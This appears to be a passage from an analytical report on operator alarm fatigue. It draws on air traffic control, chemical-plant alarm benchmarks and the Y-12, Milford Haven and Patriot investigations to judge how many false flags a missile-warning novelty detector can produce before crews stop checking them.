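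Controllers can usually judge a conflict alert for themselves. The screen shows both aircraft and their altitudes, and the controller may have watched them for several minutes and know where they are going. Manzey and colleagues similarly found that the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in their simulated chemical plant once students could look at the evidence and had time to do so.

True conflicts were also common at the five US centers. A controller who looked at an alert had a roughly even chance of finding a real problem, and would learn within a minute or two whether they had judged it correctly. Controllers can also learn which alerts to expect. In one of the FAA recordings, a pilot asks why the published approach to an airport always produces low-altitude alerts. The controller says that somebody set the wrong altitudes in the software, and that controllers have to pass on the warning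 anyway.

A missile-warning crew would find it harder to check a novelty flag. The crew can see the heat signature, the launch site and the track, but the novelty score may depend on a combination of measurements nobody can picture. The crew could instead check the classifier's answer, which is what matters for the warning. If the classifier identifies a familiar missile and the launch site, burn time and track all fit, an operator could reasonably overrule the flag. This would work well for many false flags on familiar missiles.

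It would work less well for a new missile. The crew would have no earlier example to compare it with, and might accept a wrong label because the track looked ordinary. Ground radar could help, but only once the missile came into view, which might be too late for the first report. The crew also couldn't deal with the problem in advance, as controllers often do, because it sees the launch at about the same time as the detector does. A controller sees the two aircraft pass, but the crew might wait months to learn what a foreign rocket was, or never find out.

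The air traffic results therefore apply best to flags on launches that the crew is already studying. They give little support for showing the crew flags on millions of empty sweeps, because an operator who opened one of those flags would find nothing to check.

### Chattering alarms, standing alarms and floods

Large chemical plants and power stations have thousands of possible alarms, each tied to a measurement such as a temperature, pressure or liquid level. Three common faults can make these alarms hard to use, and a novelty detector could have all three.

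A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly because the measurement hovers around the threshold. Noise in radar data can make a conflict alert chatter too. On the 10-second feed, thin cloud could move the novelty score back and forth across the threshold and produce dozens of flags about one cloud. Engineers usually treat chattering by having the alarm switch off at a lower level than it switches on, so that small fluctuations don't trigger it again.

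A standing alarm stays on for a long time, perhaps because the equipment is shut down or a sensor has failed. Operators learn to ignore it, and it can hide a new alarm on the same list. A damaged patch on a satellite's sensor could have the same effect if it kept the novelty score high on every sweep.

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. Guidance from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as an example. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes. A burst of 30 false novelty flags over five minutes would qualify as a flood. If all false flags at an α of 0.1% came in such bursts, one feed would produce a flood every three or four days, even though it averages only 8.6 flags a day.

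### Counts per operator

Matthew Bransby and James Jenkinson surveyed alarm systems at British chemical and power plants for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. They used site visits and questionnaires, according to Honeywell's *Synopsis* of a 1997 engineering colloquium. Bransby and Jenkinson (1998) concluded in *Alarming performance* that poor alarm systems can cause operators to miss critical events, and that this had contributed to several major accidents. Industry guidance later adopted a questionnaire from the survey's report on how useful operators find their alarms.

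Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, report an average of about five alarms every 10 minutes from the British work. They collected one or three months of logs from each of 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. One person normally ran each console. The Energy Institute (2011), a British professional body, published much higher averages for several industries.

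| Plants | Average alarms per 10 minutes | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| British survey | about 5 | about 720 |
| 37 consoles, 2005 | 2.3 | 331 |
| Oil and gas, 2011 | 8.3 | 1,200 |
| Petrochemicals, 2011 | 10.4 | 1,500 |
| Power, 2011 | 13.9 | 2,000 |

The 37 consoles probably performed better than the industry as a whole. Reising and Montgomery acknowledge that companies found it easiest to supply data from consoles they already monitored, which tended to be the better ones. Their figures also include shutdowns and emergencies, so alarm rates in steady operation were probably lower.

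Averages also don't show peak alarm rates. Of the 37 consoles, 35 had at least one 10-minute period with more than 30 alarms, and 24 had one with more than 100. The Energy Institute gives peaks of 180 to 350 alarms in 10 minutes, depending on the industry, and at 350 the operator would have less than two seconds for each alarm.

Operators in this position may ignore alarms even if they trust them completely. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering points out that operators who receive more alarms than they can handle must ignore some, and that plant managers can't know whether those were the right ones to ignore. This problem is different from the cry-wolf effect. Better precision would restore trust, but one person still couldn't handle 100 correct alarms in 10 minutes.

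### One alarm every 10 minutes

The best-known benchmark comes from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users based in Britain. According to an article hosted by the automation supplier Emerson, the 1999 edition of its guide, EEMUA 191, contained the first widely circulated measures of alarm performance. The International Society of Automation published its standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. IEC 62682 is the international standard on the same subject. ISA-18.2 also measures the alarm rate per operator, because a plant-wide total doesn't show how much work each person has.

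EEMUA 191 recommends an average of less than one alarm every 10 minutes in steady operation, or fewer than 144 a day. ABB, which sells control systems, calls the guide the worldwide de facto standard. The guide rates one or two alarms in 10 minutes as "manageable", more than five as likely to be over-demanding, and more than 10 as very likely to be unacceptable. After a major upset, it allows up to 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes. According to the guide, more than 100 in that time would probably make operators stop using the alarm system.

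About a third of the 37 consoles met the recommendation for steady operation, so it is achievable. Only two came close to meeting the limit after an upset, and those two may have had no serious upset during the study.

The limit of 10 has some experimental support. In an earlier study, Reising and two colleagues filmed plant operators in a realistic training simulator and estimated that responding to an alarm took 49 seconds on average. Research on mental workload suggests that people should be busy no more than 80% of the time, which allows about one alarm a minute. At the steady rate of one every 10 minutes, alarms would take about 8% of an operator's time.

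The 10-second feed delivers 60 inputs in 10 minutes, so the expected number of false flags is 60 × α. With 20 feeds it is 1,200 × α. The ratings below are EEMUA's for steady operation, except the rating for two to five alarms, which Reising and Montgomery added.

| α | One feed, flags per 10 minutes | Rating | 20 feeds, flags per 10 minutes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | Possibly over-demanding | 60 | Very likely unacceptable |
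| 1% | 0.6 | Very likely acceptable | 12 | Very likely unacceptable |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | Very likely acceptable | 1.2 | Manageable |

At an α of 5%, one feed would produce 432 false flags a day, three times the benchmark of 144. That is a heavy load, but air traffic controllers have faced a similar rate. Allendoerfer and colleagues counted 299 conflict alerts, or about three every 10 minutes, in 16 hours of data from en route sectors chosen mostly for their many alerts. But those controllers could dismiss many alerts at a glance, and they didn't have to handle that rate all day.

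The rating for one feed at an α of 1% is too generous, because only one flag in 3,500 would be correct. The benchmark measures workload and assumes somebody has already removed the useless alarms. It also covers every alarm on an operator's console, so missile alerts and equipment faults would use up part of the allowance.

A novelty flag might also take much longer to check than a plant alarm. If each check took five minutes, one flag every 10 minutes would occupy half an operator's time. To keep the load at 8%, the crew could accept only about one flag an hour, or 24 a day. That would require an α of about 0.3% for one feed and 0.014% for 20 feeds.

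### No alarm without an action

Plant engineers usually begin by asking whether an alarm should exist at all. ABB says one of EEMUA 191's main messages is that every alarm should have a predefined operator response. According to the trade publication Process Engineering's *Alarms should not undermine safety and productivity*, an alarm's legitimacy is in doubt if there is no problem or if nobody expects the operator to do anything specific. Information that is merely interesting can go on an ordinary display or into a log.

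HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends giving operators enough time to carry out their defined response before the situation gets worse. It lists the regulator's report on the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery as further reading.

Engineers call the review of a plant's alarms rationalization. For each alarm, the reviewers ask what problem it signals, what the operator should do about it, how long that takes and what would happen if the operator did nothing. If there are no good answers, they remove the alarm from the console. Otherwise, they record the reasons for keeping it and give it a priority. Many plants also look for "bad actors", the few alarms that go off most often, because fixing 10 of these can relieve operators more than reviewing hundreds that rarely go off.

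In an engineering dissertation, Snelgar identified the worst-performing alarms at one site over six months, investigated their causes, and found improvements that could reduce the alarm rate by 40%. To confirm this projection, the site would have had to log its alarms again after the changes. Feng and colleagues measured the effect of a change to a novelty detector, and found that adding 20 samples to its reference data removed most of its flags on Swahili conversations.

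Finding what separates good alarm systems from bad ones is harder. Reising and Montgomery tested 14 possible explanations for the differences in alarm rate between their consoles, including the number of alarms and control valves and how often managers checked the rate. Their best model used about eight of the 14 and explained just over half of the variation. Because it was based on only 40 sets of data, it would probably predict the alarm rate at another plant less well. They concluded that there was no "silver bullet" and recommended continuous measurement and repair.

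Alarm logs can't show whether operators respond better after an alarm review, because they record only how many alarms went off. The count could fall from 300 to 150 a day while operators still missed important alarms. To measure any improvement, a plant would need to compare operators' responses to real emergencies or realistic drills before and after the review.

### Which flags belong on the console

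A novelty flag can be correct and still fail the rule about actions. Suppose a new type of missile is heading for an allied base, and the crew would send the same warning whatever its type. A flag on that missile would be correct, but it should go into the log because the crew would do nothing differently. If the missile's type determined which cities received the warning, the same flag should go on the console.

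| Flag | Action for the crew | Place |
|---|---|---|
| On a sweep where earlier software found no event | None | Log |
| On an event whose label would change the warning | Set the label aside and check other data | Console |
| On a possible missile that the classifier called harmless | Look at the event before dismissing it | Console |
| One of many from the same cloud or sensor fault | Treat the classifier's output from that sensor with caution | One message on the console, the rest in the log |
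| After the warning has gone out, with no effect on it | None | Log |

The third row is the most important for safety because, without a flag, the crew might never look at a new missile that the classifier mistook for a forest fire. With about 8,000 preselected events a year and an α of 1%, all the flags together would come to roughly one every four days, so the crew could look at every flag on a harmless label. That would be impossible if the detector scored whole sweeps, because nearly all of them contain no missile.

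Guidance written for the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate treats generating an alarm and presenting it as separate subjects. A warning center could likewise record every flag and show the crew only a few. Someone would still have to read the log, though not urgently, and at an α of 1% it would gain more than 31,000 false flags a year from one feed. Engineers would have to group the flags by cause and start with the most frequent causes, as plants do with the alarms that sound most often. They should also check a sample of the rare causes, because a new missile would probably produce too few flags to appear near the top of the list.

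Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021) studied 370 safety reports and interviewed former controllers for *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*. They propose a similar division of signals into immediate danger, risk of harm, information that may require action, and diagnostic messages such as a radar outage. A novelty flag on a possible missile would fit the third category, and a message that a whole sensor had started to produce unfamiliar data would be diagnostic.

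Ruskin and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which people worked with up to eight automated aids. When one aid made errors, people quickly began to lose trust in the others, even though those still worked perfectly. If this happened on a warning floor, false novelty flags could make the crew less willing to believe the missile alerts, which is another reason to keep useless flags off the console.

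Hiding flags also has risks, and officials have disagreed about how much to hide. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended smaller zones in which the software suppresses low-altitude warnings. Allendoerfer and colleagues reply that letting nuisance alerts through may be more dangerous, and want better ways to suppress them. As a compromise, they propose a snooze function that would let a controller silence an alert. The alert would return if the aircraft were still in conflict 20 seconds later or if the conflict became more urgent.

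Novelty flags could work the same way. An operator could silence a flag on a distant launch, and the software would show it again if the track turned toward defended territory or radar data contradicted the classifier's result. According to Ruskin and colleagues, US controllers can't mark a conflict as already dealt with, so their system may still warn them about it. A novelty detector would need a way to mark flags as handled from the start, because a flagged object can stay in view for many sweeps and could otherwise raise a new flag every 10 seconds.

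## Investigations of alarms that were ignored or wrongly believed

Investigators partly blamed false alarms for a security failure at an American nuclear weapons plant in 2012, and too many alarms for the poor response before a British refinery exploded in 1994. They also found broken equipment and bad management in both cases. In Iraq in 2003, by contrast, American Patriot air-defense crews acted on false warnings and shot down two allied aircraft.

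### The Y-12 break-in

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for the US nuclear arsenal. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences around the building that holds the plant's highly enriched uranium. They marked the building with paint and human blood and hammered on its wall.

The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how guards responded to alarms when activists broke into the site. The guards knew the alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer inside the building searched the area with a movable camera. The rules did not allow this, partly because an intruder can see where such a camera is pointing. The camera showed two of the activists,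 who were already through the outer fence and cutting the next one, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out through the gun port or the viewing glass.

Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. The first officer to arrive told investigators he noticed the activists only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived.

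### About 200 false alarms a day

No official count of the false alarms before the break-in is public. Representative Loretta Sanchez put them in the hundreds a day at a hearing that September, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013). ExchangeMonitor's *House lawmakers more accountability for Y-12 security breach needed* gives a figure of up to 200 a day, which it attributes to classified reviews. According to Oak Ridge Today, animals set off many of the alarms, which makes those nuisance alarms in the strict sense.

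The Y-12 guards' 200 alarms a day came to about one every seven minutes, which would count as manageable for a single operator under plant guidance. Novelty detectors on 20 feeds would give a warning center roughly the same workload at a false flag rate α of 0.12%, a fairly strict setting.

The alarms were almost never right. The subcommittee's chairman called an intrusion this deep into such a plant unprecedented. Even if there had been one every year, only one alarm in 73,000 would have signalled a real intruder, a precision of about 0.001%. This is about 20 times lower than the 0.03% precision of a novelty detector on the 10-second feed with an α of 1%, and thousands of times lower than any precision the students faced in the chemical plant experiments.

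### How much the false alarms explain

The inspector general's report mentions false alarms as a cause only in a remark by a senior security official at headquarters, who thought that they and the overuse of stopgaps for broken equipment "may have led to complacency". None of the eight recommendations mentions false alarms, though the plant had by then begun to reduce their number.

Other accounts gave the false alarms more weight. ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014) summarizes a separate review by the Energy Department's safety and security office, which listed high false alarm rates, camera outages and the guards' poor response as partial causes. The strongest wording, which goes well beyond the inspector general's one hesitant sentence, comes from the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom. It wrote that investigators had found the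 staff "schooled to ignore" the sensors by persistent false alarms.

The sequence of events gives some idea of which errors false alarms could have caused. The middle column below is inferred, and no published investigation has tested it.

| What went wrong | Likely part played by false alarms | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody promptly sent an officer | Considerable | Weak procedures for several alarms at once |
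| An officer silenced an alarm without looking | Considerable | Disregard of procedure |
| An officer missed the activists on camera | Some, if he expected to see nothing | A movable camera instead of a fixed one |
| Guards took the hammering for maintenance | None, since they were judging a noise | Workers who came at night unannounced |
| The first officer failed to secure the scene | Little | Poor discipline or training |

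The officer with the camera did respond to the alarm. He looked in the right area but failed to recognize what he saw, much as Wolfe's volunteers overlooked tools that rarely appeared. A record that showed only whether guards checked each alarm would have shown his response as a success.

The hammering shows that people can learn to discount things other than alarms. Guards said that workers often turned up after dark without notice, so it was easy to assume the noise was harmless. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that runs the weapons plants, questioned this. Plant officials replied that some work did happen early in the morning, but only after an approval process that included the guard company. The inspector general couldn't reconcile the two accounts.

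### Broken cameras and cheap stopgaps

A fixed camera covering the spot where the activists entered had been out of service for about six months. Part of another device was broken, and nobody could say for how long, because routine tests had checked only that the device was sending a signal. The inspector general thought that if that device had worked, the guards would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone.

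Working cameras would also have made false alarms quicker to check. Suppose a guard can dismiss an alarm in 10 seconds by looking at a screen, but needs 10 minutes to check in person. Checking 200 alarms a day would take 33 minutes with cameras and 33 hours without them. Only some of the cameras were broken, so the real burden was smaller, but the time needed for each check rose most in the places the guards couldn't see. The students in the chemical plant experiments had also stopped checking alarms once checks took too much time from their other work.

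Y-12's managers had allowed camera repairs to wait by rating the cameras "security significant" instead of "critical". Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, rated its cameras critical, and the Energy Department required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. NNSA's deputy head told Congress in writing that sending a guard to check was often cheaper for the contractor than a repair. Yet the guard company had recently cut its roving patrols and ended nightly patrols inside the site to save money, so fewer guards were free to check.

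One company ran the alarms and cameras, and another employed the guards. The guards often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it. Oak Ridge Today describes an official letter that blamed both companies for slow camera repairs and inadequate plans for multiple alarms. The year before, the company that ran the cameras had been rated "excellent" for its security work, a rating that contributed to a $51 million fee.

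False alarms therefore seem to have been one of several causes, and the broken cameras seem at least as important. The two are hard to separate because each made the other worse. A better detector alone would have achieved little. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, an official assessment found that the plant's systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general didn't dispute this, but noted that the assessment covered only the alarm system. Tests of novelty detectors have the same gap, because they measure what the software flags but not how people respond.

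### More sensitive software on old sensors

Y-12 had just replaced its alarm system. The new one, Argus, became fully operational in May 2012, according to ExchangeMonitor. The company in charge later suggested that the change might have hurt the guards' performance that night. The project cost more than $50 million, but its managers kept many of the old sensors and wiring cabinets to stay within budget.

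Argus was more sensitive than the system it replaced, and installing it raised false and nuisance alarms by nearly 25%, according to the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). If the figure of 200 a day describes the period after the change, the old system had produced about 160. In that case, the guards had long been dealing with most of that number, so Argus can't be the main reason for whatever habits they had formed.

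The auditors also examined 27 months of alarm records, from May 2012 to July 2014. On average, more than 35% of the alarms operators handled each month were false or nuisance alarms. All but three of those months came after the break-in, when the plant was trying to reduce such alarms. Intruders didn't cause the remaining alarms either. Many presumably came from authorized work, tests and equipment faults, so the system's precision was not 65%.

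Operators told the auditors that the constant distraction made them less efficient. They also struggled with the new maps, which were cluttered with parking lots and used different labels for familiar places. Users had complained as early as June 2011, and by October their list had grown to almost 200 problems, 36 of them critical. The project manager put off dealing with them until after the switch, and security officials were asked not to raise them at the daily project meetings.

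A warning center could easily repeat this mistake by connecting a sensitive new detector to aging satellites. The detector might flag as novel every quirk of the old sensors that earlier software had ignored. Engineers would have to replace the sensors or retune the detector to tolerate the quirks, which could also hide real novelties. At Y-12, one review estimated that finishing the job properly would take about $300 million, though NNSA said nobody knew the true cost. The agency chose to start by replacing the sensors that had the worst records.

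The inspector general warned that prolonged false alarms could damage morale and that management must keep the operators from becoming complacent. The audit measured alarms and collected complaints, but it did not measure whether operators had become slower or less careful.

### The Milford Haven alarm flood

Operators can also fail to act on alarms that they trust completely. On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve that should have drained liquid from a processing vessel stayed shut, although the control system showed it as open. Operators kept the unit running, and the vessel filled. Liquid overflowed into the system that carries waste gas to the flare, where a pipe meant for gas broke. About five hours after the storm, the escaping hydrocarbons exploded and injured 26 people.

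Two operators are usually said to have received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. In a training simulator, Reising and colleagues found that operators took 49 seconds per alarm. At that pace, two people could have dealt with about 27 of the 275. The alarm rate was also 25 times the limit that plant guidance later set for the first 10 minutes after an upset.

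Most of these alarms were probably true, since the plant was failing. Milford Haven is therefore strong evidence that people can respond to only so many alarms, though the evidence it provides for the cry-wolf effect is weak.

The alarm flood explains only part of the disaster, because the trouble had been building for hours. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short case summary by the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists the excess of alarms alongside the misleading valve indication, poor maintenance, a plant alteration whose consequences nobody had assessed, and screens that gave no overview of the process. It also faults the attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. With a correct valve reading or a display that compared liquid going in with liquid coming out, the operators might have found the problem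 long before the last 11 minutes.

The investigators recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and making safety-critical alarms easy to tell from the rest. They also recommended better overview displays and training in when to shut a plant down. Most importantly for novelty flags, they advised that the plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm.

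A warning center could apply that last principle by deciding in advance what happens to a flagged classification if nobody reviews it. For example, the software might mark the missile's type as "unconfirmed" in every message until someone cleared the flag. A crew that could not keep up with a burst of 30 flags would then at least not report a doubtful label as certain. But if most flags were false, most of these messages would cast doubt on correct labels, and commanders might learn to ignore the word "unconfirmed".

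### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. According to MIT Technology Review, its software classifies the objects that the radar tracks, and the control station shows the results as icons on a screen. The battery can fire automatically or leave the decision to the crew.

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border misclassified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired, killing both airmen. On April 2, a false ballistic missile track led another Patriot unit to shoot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between these two incidents, a Patriot system wrongly tracked an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the radar.

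Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the same weeks, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The two aircraft were therefore two of 11 targets hit, which matches the 18% of engagements that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives and that the Army considered unacceptable. When a Patriot fired, the target was an enemy missile about 82% of the time. Most students in the chemical plant experiment also responded to nearly every alarm when precision was that high, so the crews' trust was unsurprising. But the crews' wrong responses killed allied aircrews, whereas the students only lost points.

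Friendly flights were so common that even very rare errors mattered. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while only nine of the targets hit were enemy missiles. Two aircraft were lost, or about one per 20,000 sorties. A test on a few thousand flights would probably have shown no such error. The same arithmetic produces large numbers of false novelty flags, but here the crews acted on the false alarms.

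### Why the crews believed the screen

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. According to the British board of inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them. The rules let them fire in self-defense. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered types from all over the world.

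The crew also had little other information. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew relied on a nearby unit to tell them what was in the air. The NORAD crews of June 1980 had been much better able to reject false data because they could check it with other command posts and against the sensors.

The British board also found that the U.S. Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had put little effort into teaching them to recognize false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge of engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. As a result, some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them "have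 atrophied".

The crew in the second shootdown may have trusted the false alarm less than it seems. By one published account, commanders had put launchers on standby as a safeguard after the loss of the Tornado. When the false missile track appeared, a command post ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as it could. If this account is right, the crew believed the track enough to prepare for it but misunderstood what the system would do once the launchers were ready.

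The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, it found that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft and the lack of any way to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. It still called the Patriot's performance a "substantial success".

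The board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had ever mustered the support for a robust fix, according to passages quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. Years of peacetime use had not led to one, perhaps because misclassifying an aircraft does no harm when nobody is allowed to fire.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, attributes the shootdowns to a mixture of human and machine failures. He is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He mainly criticizes the Army for automating most of the crew's work, drilling them in routines, and then expecting them to use expert judgment on the rare occasions when the software was wrong. A veto alone doesn't solve this, because crews need practice in using it.

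A novelty detector might have given the crew a reason to hesitate if the Tornado's track had looked unlike the tracks used to build the classifier. But the software may have failed because the track closely fitted its broad definition of a missile. In that case, even a perfect detector, like the one Guérin and colleagues simulated, might not have flagged the track, and the absence of a flag would have given the crew one more reason to fire.

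### Nights when nothing happened

Investigations start from disasters, so they can't show how often people discount alarms without harm. They can establish that guards discounted alarms on the night of the break-in, but judging how dangerous that habit is would require knowing how often the alarms guards discount are caused by intruders. If guards dismissed half of their 200 daily alarms without looking, they would do so 36,500 times a year, and nobody would open an inquiry unless an intruder got in.

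The missing nights also make it harder to find causes. If guards at every weapons plant silenced alarms without looking, one guard doing so on July 28 would not explain why the break-in happened at Y-12. Pantex is a useful comparison because it repaired its cameras faster, but its false alarm rate and its guards' habits are not public. A proper comparison would need both for several plants over several years.

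The Patriot record is better in this respect because it includes successes. If it listed only the two aircraft shot down and not the nine missiles, it would suggest that crews should never have trusted the system. But it counts only the times when a Patriot fired, and leaves out any false tracks that crews examined and rejected. If there were many of those, the crews were more skeptical than the shootdowns suggest.

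People also judge actions differently once they know how an event ended. If a deer had set off the alarms at Y-12, the officer who silenced one would have seemed efficient. The people who explain an event also have their own interests. The company that ran the alarm system pointed to the newness of Argus, NNSA blamed the companies in its letter, and members of Congress blamed everyone involved.

Unannounced tests would give much better evidence, because they measure how guards respond to true alarms on an ordinary night. The deputy energy secretary told Congress that his department would use more tests with little or no notice. The tests have to be real surprises, and Y-12 has a poor record of keeping them secret. Two guards had seen computer simulations of four test scenarios in advance, according to a 2004 report by the inspector general, who also heard of similar behavior going back to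 the mid-1980s. At the 2012 hearing, Sanchez mentioned reports of possible cheating on an inspection that the government had ordered because of the break-in.

Engineers could test whether a missile-warning crew notices the novelty flag by feeding an invented missile into the live data. Such a test could itself cause a false alarm, as simulated data did at NORAD on November 9, 1979. The test data would need a marking that every command post further along the chain could see but the crew couldn't.
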